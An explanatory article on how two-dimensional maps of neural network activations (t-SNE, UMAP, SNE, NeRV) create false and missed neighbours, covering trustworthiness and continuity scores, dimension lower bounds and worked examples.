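# Distortions in low-dimensional embeddings of neural network activations

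## What are false and missed neighbours in a map of activations?

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, in a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, and passes it to the next layer. An activation may contain a hundred numbers or several thousand, and the individual numbers may not mean anything to a person. Researchers who want to see how a network has arranged its inputs therefore often compress each activation into two coordinates and draw a scatterplot. This scatterplot is a low-dimensional embedding of the activations, or a map for short, and inputs with similar activations are supposed to be close together on it.

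Two inputs are false neighbours if a map puts them side by side although their activations are far apart, and missed neighbours if it puts them far apart although their activations are close. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the methods for drawing such maps, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) say that compressing data into few dimensions typically distorts it. Distortion matters, they explain, because people see objects that lie near each other as similar and objects in separate areas as distinct, and that impression is hard to shake off even when it is wrong.

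### How researchers plot activations

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they made such a plot in *Spatial Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a local rule sets each cell's next state from the states around it. They ran inputs through a trained network and collected 6,400 activations of 128 numbers each at every stage they examined. They reduced the 128 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. They ran t-SNE with Euclidean (straight-line) distance and a perplexity of 30, which sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE takes each point to have. They coloured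 the same map by each of two labels, and they treat the pictures as qualitative evidence only.

Another researcher could make several of these steps differently, and the choice of distance is easy to overlook. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses Euclidean distance, for a map of the second-to-last layer of a classifier of astronomical images. *Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS* (2026) uses cosine distance for a map of about 20,000 activations of 128 numbers each. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so two activations can be close by one measure and far apart by the other. Whether a neighbour is true or false therefore depends on the chosen distance. Both papers make their maps with UMAP, a relative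 of t-SNE that links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and then lays the graph out by attraction and repulsion.

Researchers usually use these maps to judge which activations are close together and which are separate. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) presents maps for layers 1 to 28 of the language model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using the same test questions in different languages as inputs. The points cluster by language in the layers near the input and output and mix in the middle layers, which the paper takes as a sign that the middle layers encode meaning more than wording. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) compares activations layer by layer under a prompt for quick thinking and a prompt for deep thinking, and interprets clearer clustering or larger separation on the t-SNE map as a stronger difference between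 the activations. In maps like these, false neighbours could cause some of the mixing, and missed neighbours could cause some of the separation.

In the recipe above, the labels only determine the colour of each dot, after the method has fixed its position. Other methods, called supervised projections, take the labels as input together with the activations and use them to decide where the points go. Both kinds produce a scatterplot of coloured dots, so a reader has to check the caption or the code to find out which kind was used.

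Using class labels to make a map can change it a lot. In *Steering Distortions to Preserve Classes and Neighbors in Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*, Colange, Peltonen and colleagues compare maps made with and without labels for an artificial data set with three clusters. They labelled the points in one cluster green or pink at random, so the two classes occupy the same region. The t-SNE map, which ignores the labels, keeps that cluster in one piece with the colours mixed. A supervised version of UMAP splits it by colour. Someone who saw only the UMAP map and assumed the colours were added afterwards would wrongly conclude that green and pink points differ in the data.

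### Counting the errors

A point's neighbours are commonly defined as either the k points nearest to it, for some fixed number k, or all the points within a fixed radius. Under either definition, each point has one neighbourhood among the activations and another on the map. A false neighbour is in the neighbourhood on the map but not in the one among the activations, and a missed neighbour is the reverse. Whether a point counts as false or missed depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, if an input has the seventh-closest activation to a given one but is the fourth-closest on the map, it is a false neighbour at k = 5 and a true one at k = 10.

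Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, treat the map as a kind of search engine. The user picks a point i as the query, and the points around it on the map are the search results. The relevant items are the point's neighbours in the original data. Suppose the map neighbourhood has $k_i$ points, the original neighbourhood has $r_i$ points, and $N_{TP,i}$ points belong to both. Then the two standard measures of a search carry over:

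$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{N_{TP,i}}{k_i}, \qquad \text{recall}(i) = \frac{N_{TP,i}}{r_i}.$$

False neighbours lower precision and missed neighbours lower recall. If a point has 20 true neighbours, and a circle around it on the map encloses 30 points of which 15 are true neighbours, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.75. Averages over all points give the precision and recall of the whole map. Venna and colleagues also let the user set one penalty for each false neighbour and another for each missed one. They show that, with suitable scaling, the map with the lowest total penalty has the best weighted combination of precision and recall. There was some need for such a measure, since 28 of the 69 dimensionality reduction papers from 2000 to 2006 in a survey they cite offered only pictures as evidence of quality.

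They illustrate this with points on the surface of a sphere, which they map to the plane in two ways. The first map cuts the sphere open and unfolds it. Points close together on this map were close on the sphere, so precision is high, but points on either side of the cut end up at opposite edges and become missed neighbours. The second map squashes the sphere flat. Points that were close stay close, so recall is high, but the front and back of the sphere overlap, which fills each neighbourhood with false neighbours. Lee and Verleysen, in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, call these two behaviours tearing and crushing.

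When both neighbourhoods consist of the k nearest points, every point has as many false neighbours as missed ones, in any map. If the two neighbourhoods share s points, the map neighbourhood contains k − s false neighbours and the original neighbourhood contains k − s missed ones. Lee and Verleysen note that whenever a true neighbour drops out, an incorrect one takes its place. Precision and recall are also equal, so a plain count measures the overall quality of a map but does not show whether the map separates true neighbours or brings distant points together.

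One solution is to let the two neighbourhoods differ in size. Venna and colleagues do this with fixed radii, because a circle of a given radius encloses many points where the map is crowded and few where it is sparse. For their curves of precision against recall, they fix the original neighbourhood at 20 points and vary the number of points retrieved from the map between 1 and 100. The other solution is to keep k the same in the original space and on the map and measure how bad each error is, which requires ranks.

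### Trustworthiness and continuity

The rank of point j from point i is j's place in the queue when all other points line up by distance from i, so the nearest has rank 1 and the farthest of N points has rank N − 1. Each point has a rank in the original data, r(i, j), and a rank on the map, $\hat r(i, j)$. Let $U_k(i)$ be the set of false neighbours of i and $V_k(i)$ the set of missed ones. Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, define a score for each kind of error, and with Z(k) for the normaliser the scores are

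$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z(k)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z(k)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \bigl(\hat r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

T is trustworthiness and C is continuity. Trustworthiness penalises a false neighbour by 1 unit if its original rank is k + 1, and by N − 1 − k units if it is the farthest point in the original data. Continuity penalises missed neighbours in the same way, using their ranks in the map. False and missed neighbours are equal in number, but their total penalties can differ, so the difference between the two scores shows which kind of error is more severe.

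The normaliser is the largest penalty the ranks allow. When k is less than half of N, the worst that can happen to a point is that its k map neighbours are the k points farthest from it in the data, with ranks N − 1, N − 2 and so on down to N − k. Subtracting k from each of these ranks and adding up gives k(2N − 3k − 1)/2, and there are N points. When k is larger, fewer than k points lie outside the original neighbourhood, and the sum stops sooner:

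$$Z(k) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{Nk(2N-3k-1)}{2} & \text{if } k < N/2 \\[2ex] \dfrac{N(N-k)(N-k-1)}{2} & \text{if } k \ge N/2 \end{cases}$$

The second line matters in practice. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* evaluates both scores on maps of microbiome data, using neighbourhoods of about 8% and about 75% of the data. At 75%, the expression in the first line is negative. The trustworthiness function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, defaults to k = 5 and avoids the problem by raising an error unless k is less than half the number of points.

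A score of 1 means that every neighbourhood is intact, but a useless map doesn't score 0. In *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues estimated that neighbourhoods drawn at random would get about 0.5 on both scores. This makes sense when k is small compared with N, because a random point is on average halfway down the ranking by distance and so receives about half of the maximum penalty. A trustworthiness of 0.75 is then roughly midway between a random map and a perfect one.

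### Six points on a circle

Six equally spaced points on a circle, labelled A to F in order, are enough to illustrate this. With k = 2, each point's neighbours are the two beside it, so A's are B and F. B and F are equally far from A, as are C and E. Tied points get the lower of the ranks they share, so relative to A, B and F have rank 1, C and E have rank 3, and D, directly opposite, has rank 5. The normaliser is 6 × 2 × (12 − 6 − 1)/2 = 30.

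Here are two one-dimensional maps of the circle. The first cuts it between F and A and lays it out as a line with A at one end and F at the other. The second flattens it onto the diameter from A to D, so that B lands on F and C on E. The errors are as follows.

| Map | Point | False neighbour (rank on the circle) | Missed neighbour (rank on the map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | A | C (3) | F (5) |
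| Cut | F | D (3) | A (5) |
| Flattened | B | F (3) | C (3) |
| Flattened | C | E (3) | B (3) |
| Flattened | E | C (3) | F (3) |
| Flattened | F | B (3) | E (3) |

The penalty for each error is its rank minus 2. On the cut circle, the two false neighbours have a penalty of 1 each, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. The two missed neighbours have a penalty of 3 each, because A and F were side by side and are now at opposite ends of the line, so continuity is 1 − 6/30, or 0.80. The flattened circle has four false neighbours and four missed ones, each with a penalty of 1, so both scores are 1 − 4/30, or 0.87.

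The flattened circle has twice as many missed neighbours as the cut one but better continuity, because it moves none of them far. The cut circle is better by a simple count. It keeps 10 of the 12 neighbour relations, giving a precision and recall of 0.83 each, while the flattened circle keeps 8, giving 0.67 for each. Which map is better depends on whether one large displacement is worse than several small ones, and the formulas have that judgement built in. The scores should also be compared with a random baseline, since with so few points and so many ties, drawing two neighbours at random for each point would give an average trustworthiness of 0.6.

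Counting neighbours within a fixed radius separates the two errors more cleanly. Let the circle have radius 1, so that adjacent points are 1 apart, and keep that spacing on the cut line. On the circle and on both maps, count points as neighbours if they are within 1.2 of each other. On the cut line, A now has only B as a neighbour. It has missed F and gained no false neighbours, and F has likewise missed A, so the map has a mean precision of 1 and a mean recall of 0.83. On the flattened circle, B has four neighbours, A, C, E and F. E and F are false, and no true neighbour is missed. Over all six points, the mean recall is 1 and the mean precision is 0.67. As in the sphere example, the cut map only tears and the flattened map only crushes.

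The rule for handling ties changes the result. Venna and Kaski average the best and worst scores that the tied ranks permit, which gives the cut circle 0.90 and 0.80 and the flattened circle 0.80 for both. The flattened circle therefore loses its lead in continuity. Lee and Verleysen break ties by the order in which the points are listed. Exact ties should be rare among distances between real activations, but they are common in symmetrical toy examples like this one.

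### What the two scores leave open

When a map can't avoid both errors, Kaski and colleagues argue that false neighbours do more harm. They reason that viewers notice points that are close together, so false neighbours mislead them, whereas a missed neighbour only hides a similarity they might find later by other means. This argument works well for their own case, a biologist looking for genes that behave alike, but less well for activations, where the claim is often that a network separates two groups of inputs. Missed neighbours can create the appearance of such a separation, which misleads viewers as much as false neighbours do.

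Trustworthiness and continuity add up errors in the neighbourhoods of single points. Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021) found that these scores fail to measure how reliably a map shows the relations between clusters, and they propose two other scores for this, Steadiness and Cohesiveness. A map may have excellent trustworthiness at k = 5 even if the arrangement of its clusters has little to do with the data.

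Papers with labelled data often report k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) accuracy, which is how often a point's label matches the majority label of its k nearest other points. Colange and colleagues object that on a map this score depends only on the classes and does not account for the neighbourhood structure, so points of the same class can swap places on the map without changing the score.

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much farther points lie from the nearest other cluster than from their own. *SENSE* (2025), for example, uses it to judge UMAP maps of a network's activations. If the score is computed from distances in the map, a high value shows that the clusters look well separated there, but the calculation does not use the original activations.

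## Can any two-dimensional map keep every neighbour?

For some data, every two-dimensional map contains errors, whatever method is used to draw it. The simplest example is a set of points that are all the same distance from one another. A plane can hold at most three such points, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Three dimensions can hold four, as the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, n equidistant points form a regular simplex, which needs n − 1 dimensions. A map of 1,000 equidistant activations would therefore need 999 coordinates to show every distance correctly.

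*FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024) describes how, as the number of dimensions grows, the distances between points tend to become large compared with the variation among them, leaving the points nearly equidistant. Two or three dimensions cannot reproduce such distances, so stochastic neighbour embedding tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead.

For a regular simplex this is easy. If the radius that defines neighbours is smaller than the common distance, no point has any neighbours, and if it is larger, all points are neighbours. Points spaced out along a line can represent either case. The difficulty begins when the distances are slightly unequal. A proof by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, implies that if every point is to have k neighbours, any pattern of neighbours can occur among points that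 are 1 apart if they are not neighbours and $\sqrt{1-1/k}$ apart if they are. With k = 30 the second distance is 0.983. Data can therefore be within 2% of a regular simplex and have a pattern of neighbours that does not fit in the plane. (t-SNE is also unstable on data like these, as a later section explains.)

### What counts as keeping a neighbour

Snoeck and colleagues represent the data as a graph, with an edge between every two points that are neighbours. A map α-preserves this graph if there is a single radius r such that any two points u and v satisfy

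$$u, v \text{ neighbours} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{map distance} < r, \qquad u, v \text{ not neighbours} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{map distance} \ge \alpha r.$$

At α = 1, a reader who knows r can recover the whole graph by joining all pairs closer than r, so precision and recall at that radius are both 1. Values above 1 also require a gap between the distances of neighbours and those of non-neighbours, while values below 1 let the distances overlap, so that at α = 0.5 two non-neighbours may be as close as r/2. Values of 2 or more are almost always impossible, because two points that share a neighbour are less than 2r apart on the map, even if they are not neighbours.

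The definition puts no limit on how a map distorts longer distances. But it is stricter in one way than the k-nearest-neighbour scores of the previous section, because r must be the same everywhere on the map. A map can have perfect trustworthiness at k = 5 and still fail the test at α = 1 if its points are much denser in some places than in others.

### Too many points around one point

A star graph shows why dimension matters. It has a central point, the hub, whose neighbours, the leaves, are not neighbours of each other. At α = 1, every leaf must be less than r from the hub and at least r from every other leaf. Two leaves 60° apart or less, as seen from the hub, would be less than r from each other, so every pair must be more than 60° apart. At most five leaves can meet this condition in a plane.

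In d dimensions, balls of radius r/2 around the leaves don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 3r/2 around the hub, so there can be at most $3^d$ leaves. With n leaves, d must therefore be at least log n / log 3. In *Embeddings of Graphs in Euclidean Spaces*, Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová list an inequality that gives the same result. This volume argument is cruder than the argument from angles, since it rules out the plane only for ten or more leaves, but it works in any number of dimensions. Allowing overlap raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.5, comparing areas in the same way gives at most 25 leaves in the plane.

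Snoeck and colleagues extend this argument to all graphs and to any space with a notion of distance, including curved and irregular ones. Such spaces may have no coordinates to count, so the researchers use the doubling dimension, the smallest whole number $d$ such that $2^d$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. In the plane, four discs of half the radius have the same total area as the full disc but cannot cover it without overlapping, so four are too few. Eight ($2^3$) are enough, so the plane has doubling dimension 3.

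Let P be the smallest number of groups into which the points can be divided so that all members of a group are neighbours of each other. Let Δ be the largest number of steps between any two points along the edges of the graph. Each step covers less than r on the map, so all the points lie within Δr of each other. Now cover the map with balls of radius αr/2. Points in the same ball are less than αr apart, so they must all be neighbours, and at least P balls are needed. But a space of doubling dimension d never needs more than $(4\Delta/\alpha)^d$ balls here, which gives

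$$d \ge \frac{\log P}{\log(4\Delta/\alpha)}.$$

A star has a large P and a Δ of only 2, so it needs many dimensions. A ring of points, each a neighbour of the next, also has a large P, but its Δ is large too, and it is easy to draw in two dimensions.

### A million points or 34

Most graphs resemble the star more than the ring. Suppose that a coin toss decides for each pair of points whether they are neighbours. Any two points then almost certainly share a neighbour, so Δ is 2, and groups of mutual neighbours are small. Snoeck and colleagues prove that for more than 82 points, all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of graphs need a dimension of at least

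$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}.$$

The bound grows without limit, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for typical graphs of every size. But the growth is very slow. At α = 1 the bound equals (log₂ n − 2)/6, which is about 1.9 for 10,000 points. It exceeds 3, the value for the plane, only when n is above $2^{20}$ (about a million). At α = 0.5 the threshold is $2^{26}$ (about 67 million). Most maps of activations have far fewer points, so this formula alone doesn't show that they must contain errors.

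A much stronger bound holds for exact recovery in Euclidean space, the ordinary flat space of scatterplots. A graph's sphericity is the smallest number of Euclidean dimensions in which it can be drawn with neighbours within a fixed radius of each other and all other pairs farther apart. In 1989 Reiterman and colleagues used a closely related definition, based on scalar products instead of distances, and proved that for n of 38 or more, all but 1/n of graphs with n points need at least n/15 − 1 dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues adapt the proof to distances and get n/15 − 1/4 for all but a fraction $2^{-n}$ of graphs. Almost all graphs with 34 or more points therefore can't be drawn exactly in the plane, and almost all graphs with 10,000 points need at least 667 dimensions.

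The proof compares the number of possible neighbour graphs with the number that a map in the plane can show. Among 34 points there are 561 pairs, and each pair may or may not be neighbours, so there are $2^{561}$ possible graphs. A map of these points in the plane has 68 coordinates, and whether a pair is closer than r depends on the sign of a quadratic polynomial in those coordinates. By a theorem of Warren, the 561 polynomials can produce fewer than $2^{510}$ combinations of signs. Maps in the plane can therefore show fewer than one in $2^{51}$ of the possible graphs.

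The logarithmic bound is much weaker because it covers more cases. It has to hold in every metric space, and some metric spaces can represent some graphs in far fewer dimensions than Euclidean space can. For example, if the distance between two points is the number of steps between them in the graph, any graph fits exactly into a space whose doubling dimension is at most log₂ n, rounded up. The bound also applies when α is below 1, and then some multiple of log n dimensions is enough even in Euclidean space. Only exact recovery requires a number of Euclidean dimensions that grows in proportion to n.

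The general proof also uses loose bounds at each step, so a million points is far more than needed for exact recovery in the plane to fail. A star with six leaves is enough to make it fail, and a random graph on 38 points contains 42 such stars on average.

For a given data set, there may be no quick way to tell whether a perfect map exists. *Universal geometric non-embedding of random regular graphs* (2025) notes that deciding whether a graph can be drawn exactly in a Euclidean space of fixed dimension is NP-hard for any dimension above one, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. It is easier to look for a six-leaf star, and finding one rules out a perfect map in two dimensions.

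### Sparse and clustered graphs

In these random graphs each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 gives each point only about 30 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues also consider random graphs in which every point has exactly k neighbours, and the required dimension still grows with n, roughly as log n / log log n. With k = 30 and α = 1, their formula rules out the plane only at about ten million points. Stars again rule out exact recovery in the plane with far fewer points, because in large graphs of this kind few of a point's 30 neighbours are neighbours of each other. Reiterman and colleagues had already shown that the dimension can grow without limit when every point has just three neighbours. Sparse graphs still need far fewer than n/15 dimensions, since a multiple of k² log n is enough for exact recovery in Euclidean space.

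One might expect clustered data to be easier. To test this, Snoeck and colleagues use the planted-partition model, in which the points belong to m clusters, two points in the same cluster are neighbours with probability p, and two points in different clusters are neighbours with a lower probability q. For clusters of equal size, the dimension is very likely to be at least

$$\frac{(1-\xi)\log n + \xi \log(m/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)}, \qquad \xi = p - q + pq.$$

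If p is 1, then ξ is 1 and the bound no longer depends on the number of points. All members of a cluster are then neighbours, so when α is below 1 a map can put them on the same spot and only has to arrange the clusters. For any p below 1 the bound still grows with n, though possibly very slowly. With ten clusters, p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and α = 1, it rules out a two-dimensional map only at around $10^{19}$ points. The result therefore shows that clusters don't remove the obstacle in principle, but it is of little use for data sets of ordinary size.

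Clustered data becomes harder to map again if the map must leave a gap between each point's neighbours and the rest. Suppose that two points share a cluster, and that a point v in another cluster is a neighbour of only one of them. On the map, v must be within r of that point and at least αr from the other, so the two must be more than (α − 1)r apart. The cluster therefore can't shrink to a spot, and the required dimension grows with log n even if p is 1. Snoeck and colleagues point out that these results are consistent with proofs that t-SNE displays well-separated clusters as clusters, because those proofs concern the overall grouping and not each point's neighbours.

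### How many dimensions do activations have?

The main reservation about these theorems is that activations do not form random graphs. In the coin-toss model, two neighbours of the same point are no more likely to be neighbours than any other pair. Real data have more order, and de Bodt and colleagues note that data in many fields vary in far fewer dimensions than the number of measurements. If a layer's activations lay on a flat sheet rolled up in 4,096-dimensional space, a map could unroll the sheet and keep every neighbour, though a closed surface such as a sphere would still have to be cut or squashed. Snoeck and colleagues leave data of this kind as an open problem, along with the question of what fraction of neighbourhoods a map can keep when it can't keep them all.

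The relevant property is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a typical point. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances $T_1$ and $T_2$ from each of the N points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbour:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{T_2(i)}{T_1(i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, volume grows quickly with radius, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than its nearest. If it is typically 65% farther, the estimated dimension is about 2, and if it is 5% farther, the estimated dimension is about 20.

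Recent estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language model activations are mostly well above 2. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 numbers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds a range of about 5 to 38 for activations of 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses 100-word passages from Wikipedia and finds the highest values in the middle layers, where they are orders of magnitude below the more than 3,500 numbers in each activation.

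If these estimates are roughly right, the star argument applies to activations without any assumption about random graphs. In 20 dimensions, two random directions are less than 60° apart only about 1% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the plane. Most neighbours of a point are therefore not neighbours of each other, and a point with 30 neighbours will almost certainly have six of which no two are neighbours, while the plane allows at most five.

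The estimates are open to serious doubt. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and related estimators fall far below the true value when that value is high. This bias by itself would strengthen the case against a perfect map. But they also prove that a layer can't increase the intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, which is true of the layers in most networks. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of image networks and of Llama, Mistral and Pythia language models, so the error can't be just a constant bias. For language models, the true dimension is zero under the formal definition, because finite sequences of tokens produce only isolated points.

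Activations with a dimension of zero can still be hard to map, since any finite set of points has dimension zero, including the corners of a regular simplex. The formal definition concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas a map has to arrange points that are some distance apart. The distances used to estimate dimension are therefore more useful here than the estimates themselves. Schulte and Rügamer measured these distances on 10,000 text prompts and found that in the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grow by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. The ratios between the distances move towards one, so the activations become more nearly equidistant and closer to a regular simplex. Small differences in distance then decide which points are neighbours, and there is little room in a two-dimensional map to show them.

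## How does stochastic neighbour embedding trade one error for the other?

If a map of activations can't avoid errors, the method used to draw it determines which kind it mostly contains. Stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis introduced in 2002, turns distances into probabilities and looks for the map whose probabilities best match the data's. The measure of that match determines how heavily SNE penalises missed neighbours relative to false ones. Later methods such as t-SNE and NeRV keep this scheme but change either the measure or how distances on the map become probabilities.

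### SNE step by step

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), a reissue of the 2008 article in which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE, starts from the original SNE. Imagine that each point i picks one other point as its neighbour, and that close points are more likely picks than distant ones. SNE makes the probability of picking j fall with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

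$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of input i, and $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve around it. The user doesn't choose the widths directly but sets the perplexity, which for the probabilities around point i is

$$2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

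If k points share the probability equally, the perplexity is exactly k. For each point, SNE searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, typically between 5 and 50.

Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 1 and 2.72. With a width of 1, their probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the perplexity is 2.2, so the point has two real neighbours and a trace of a third. If all three distances doubled, the search would return a width of 2 and the same probabilities. An isolated activation therefore gets as many neighbours as one in a dense region, however far away they are. (The probabilities also stay the same if every squared distance grows by the same amount, which matters for the gaps discussed in the next section.)

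SNE then computes probabilities for the positions $y_i$ on the map, this time with one fixed width for all points:

$$q_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert y_i-y_k\rVert^2\right)}$$

On a perfect map, every q would equal the corresponding p. SNE measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its cost is the sum over all points:

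$$C = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i,q_i), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_i,q_i) = \sum_{j\ne i} p_{j|i}\left(\log p_{j|i}-\log q_{j|i}\right)$$

To lower the cost, SNE scatters the points at random near the centre of the map and then moves them in small steps against the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 2\sum_j \left(p_{j|i}-q_{j|i}+p_{i|j}-q_{i|j}\right)(y_i-y_j).$$

SNE moves the points as if a spring connected every pair. A spring pulls two points together if they are too far apart on the map for their similarity in the data, and pushes them apart if they are too close. SNE can get stuck in a poor arrangement that no small step improves, so it adds random noise to the positions early on and gradually reduces it. Users commonly run it several times to find settings that work.

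### The two directions of the KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(p,q) weights each logarithm by the probability in the data, while KL(q,p) weights it by the probability on the map. Two maps of the earlier point with p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) show the effect. Map A keeps one true neighbour close but moves the other as far away as the third point, which gives q = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Map B puts all three points at the same distance, which gives q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and makes the third point a false neighbour. With natural logarithms, the three points contribute as follows (each figure is rounded separately).

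| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p,q), map A | −0.33 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.24 |
| KL(p,q), map B | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| KL(q,p), map A | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.58 |
| KL(q,p), map B | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

KL(p,q) is almost four times as large for map A as for map B, because the lost neighbour has a large p and a small q. The false neighbour on map B has a small p, so its term is close to zero, and the divergence comes almost entirely from the probability that the map takes from the true neighbours. In KL(q,p), the false neighbour has the largest term, and map B has the larger divergence.

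The difference grows as the third point moves farther away in the data. As its p approaches zero, KL(p,q) for map B rises only to log 1.5, or 0.41, while KL(q,p) rises without limit. SNE uses KL(p,q), so it can put very distant activations side by side for only a small, bounded penalty.

Venna and colleagues prove that the two divergences correspond to recall and precision if every point either is a neighbour or is not. Suppose that the r true neighbours of a point share nearly all of p equally, and all other points together share a tiny remainder δ. Let the k neighbours on the map divide q in the same way. A missed neighbour then has a p of about 1/r and a q that is proportional to δ, so it adds about (1/r) log(1/δ) to KL(p,q). A false neighbour adds almost nothing, because its p is itself proportional to δ. Summing over all points gives, for small δ,

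$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) \approx (1-\text{recall})\log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q,p) \approx (1-\text{precision})\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

These are only the largest terms. Even if a map misses no neighbours, KL(p,q) still contains log(k/r), which is log 1.5 in the example. When the probabilities vary smoothly, each direction of the divergence also depends on the other error, as the 0.58 for map A shows.

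### Setting the balance with NeRV

Venna and Kaski (2007), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction as Information Retrieval*, first pointed out that SNE optimises recall, and they extended it into a method that can also take precision into account. The later paper by Venna and colleagues derives this method, the Neighbor Retrieval Visualizer (NeRV), from what each error costs the user. If a false neighbour costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed one $C_{MISS}$, the cost of the errors around point i is

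$$E_i = N_{FP,i}\,C_{FP} + N_{MISS,i}\,C_{MISS}.$$

Now let the cost of a miss depend on how many true neighbours there are to find, so that $C_{MISS} = C'_{MISS}/r_i$, and divide by the number of points retrieved, $k_i$:

$$\frac{E_i}{k_i} = C_{FP}\bigl(1-\text{precision}(i)\bigr) + \frac{C'_{MISS}}{k_i}\bigl(1-\text{recall}(i)\bigr)$$

This cost treats all false neighbours alike, whether they are just outside the true neighbourhood or at the far end of the data. It also ignores the order of the neighbours. Venna and colleagues therefore replace the two terms with the KL divergences, and the two costs with a single setting between 0 and 1, called tau here (they write it as λ):

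$$E_{\mathrm{NeRV}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl[\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,q_i) + (1-\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i,p_i)\Bigr]$$

At τ = 1 the weighted sum equals the SNE objective, apart from a constant factor. At τ = 0, under the approximation above, only false neighbours count. At τ = 0.1 an error in precision is weighted nine times as heavily as a similar error in recall. In the three-neighbour example, the weighted sum is lower for map A, which loses a true neighbour, only when τ is below about 0.10. The user would therefore have to consider false neighbours roughly nine times as bad as missed ones for that map to score better under NeRV. This threshold for τ applies only to these probabilities, and it would be higher if the false neighbour were farther away in the data.

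Venna and colleagues made the first section's two maps of a sphere by minimising KL(q,p) for the one that is cut open and folded out, and KL(p,q) for the one that is squashed flat. They measured precision and recall by taking each point's 75 nearest neighbours on the sphere as the true ones and retrieving more and more points from the map. Precision on the cut sphere starts high but drops well before recall is high. On the squashed sphere, it starts lower but declines less as recall rises.

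### How NeRV compares with other methods

Venna and colleagues compared NeRV with 11 other methods that don't use labels, on six data sets. Two were artificial sets of points from an S-shaped sheet, one with noise and one without. The others were 400 photographs of 40 people's faces, the activity of 1,600 mouse genes in 45 tissues, 1,278 human gene expression samples, and 823 year-long windows of weekly seawater temperatures.

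NeRV had the best combination of the two KL divergences on all six data sets, as expected, since it optimises that combination. It also did best on all six by trustworthiness and continuity, which are a fairer test. By the area under the ordinary precision–recall curve, it was best on four. The best methods on the other two were curvilinear component analysis (CCA), which preserves only distances between points that are close on the map, and curvilinear distance analysis (CDA), a variant of CCA that measures distance along the data's surface.

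The comparison favours NeRV in one respect, because Venna and colleagues tuned the other methods by a score based on their own new measures. However, they fixed NeRV's neighbourhood size at 20 while tuning those of its competitors. They chose tau by the same score for the precision–recall curves. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, so no single setting was best for all data.

A further test used 698 computer-generated images of a face and defined each image's true neighbours as those with the most similar pose and lighting. The methods had to reproduce these neighbourhoods from the pixels alone. NeRV was best on the two KL divergences and on trustworthiness, but CDA was slightly better on ordinary precision and recall, and two other methods had higher continuity.

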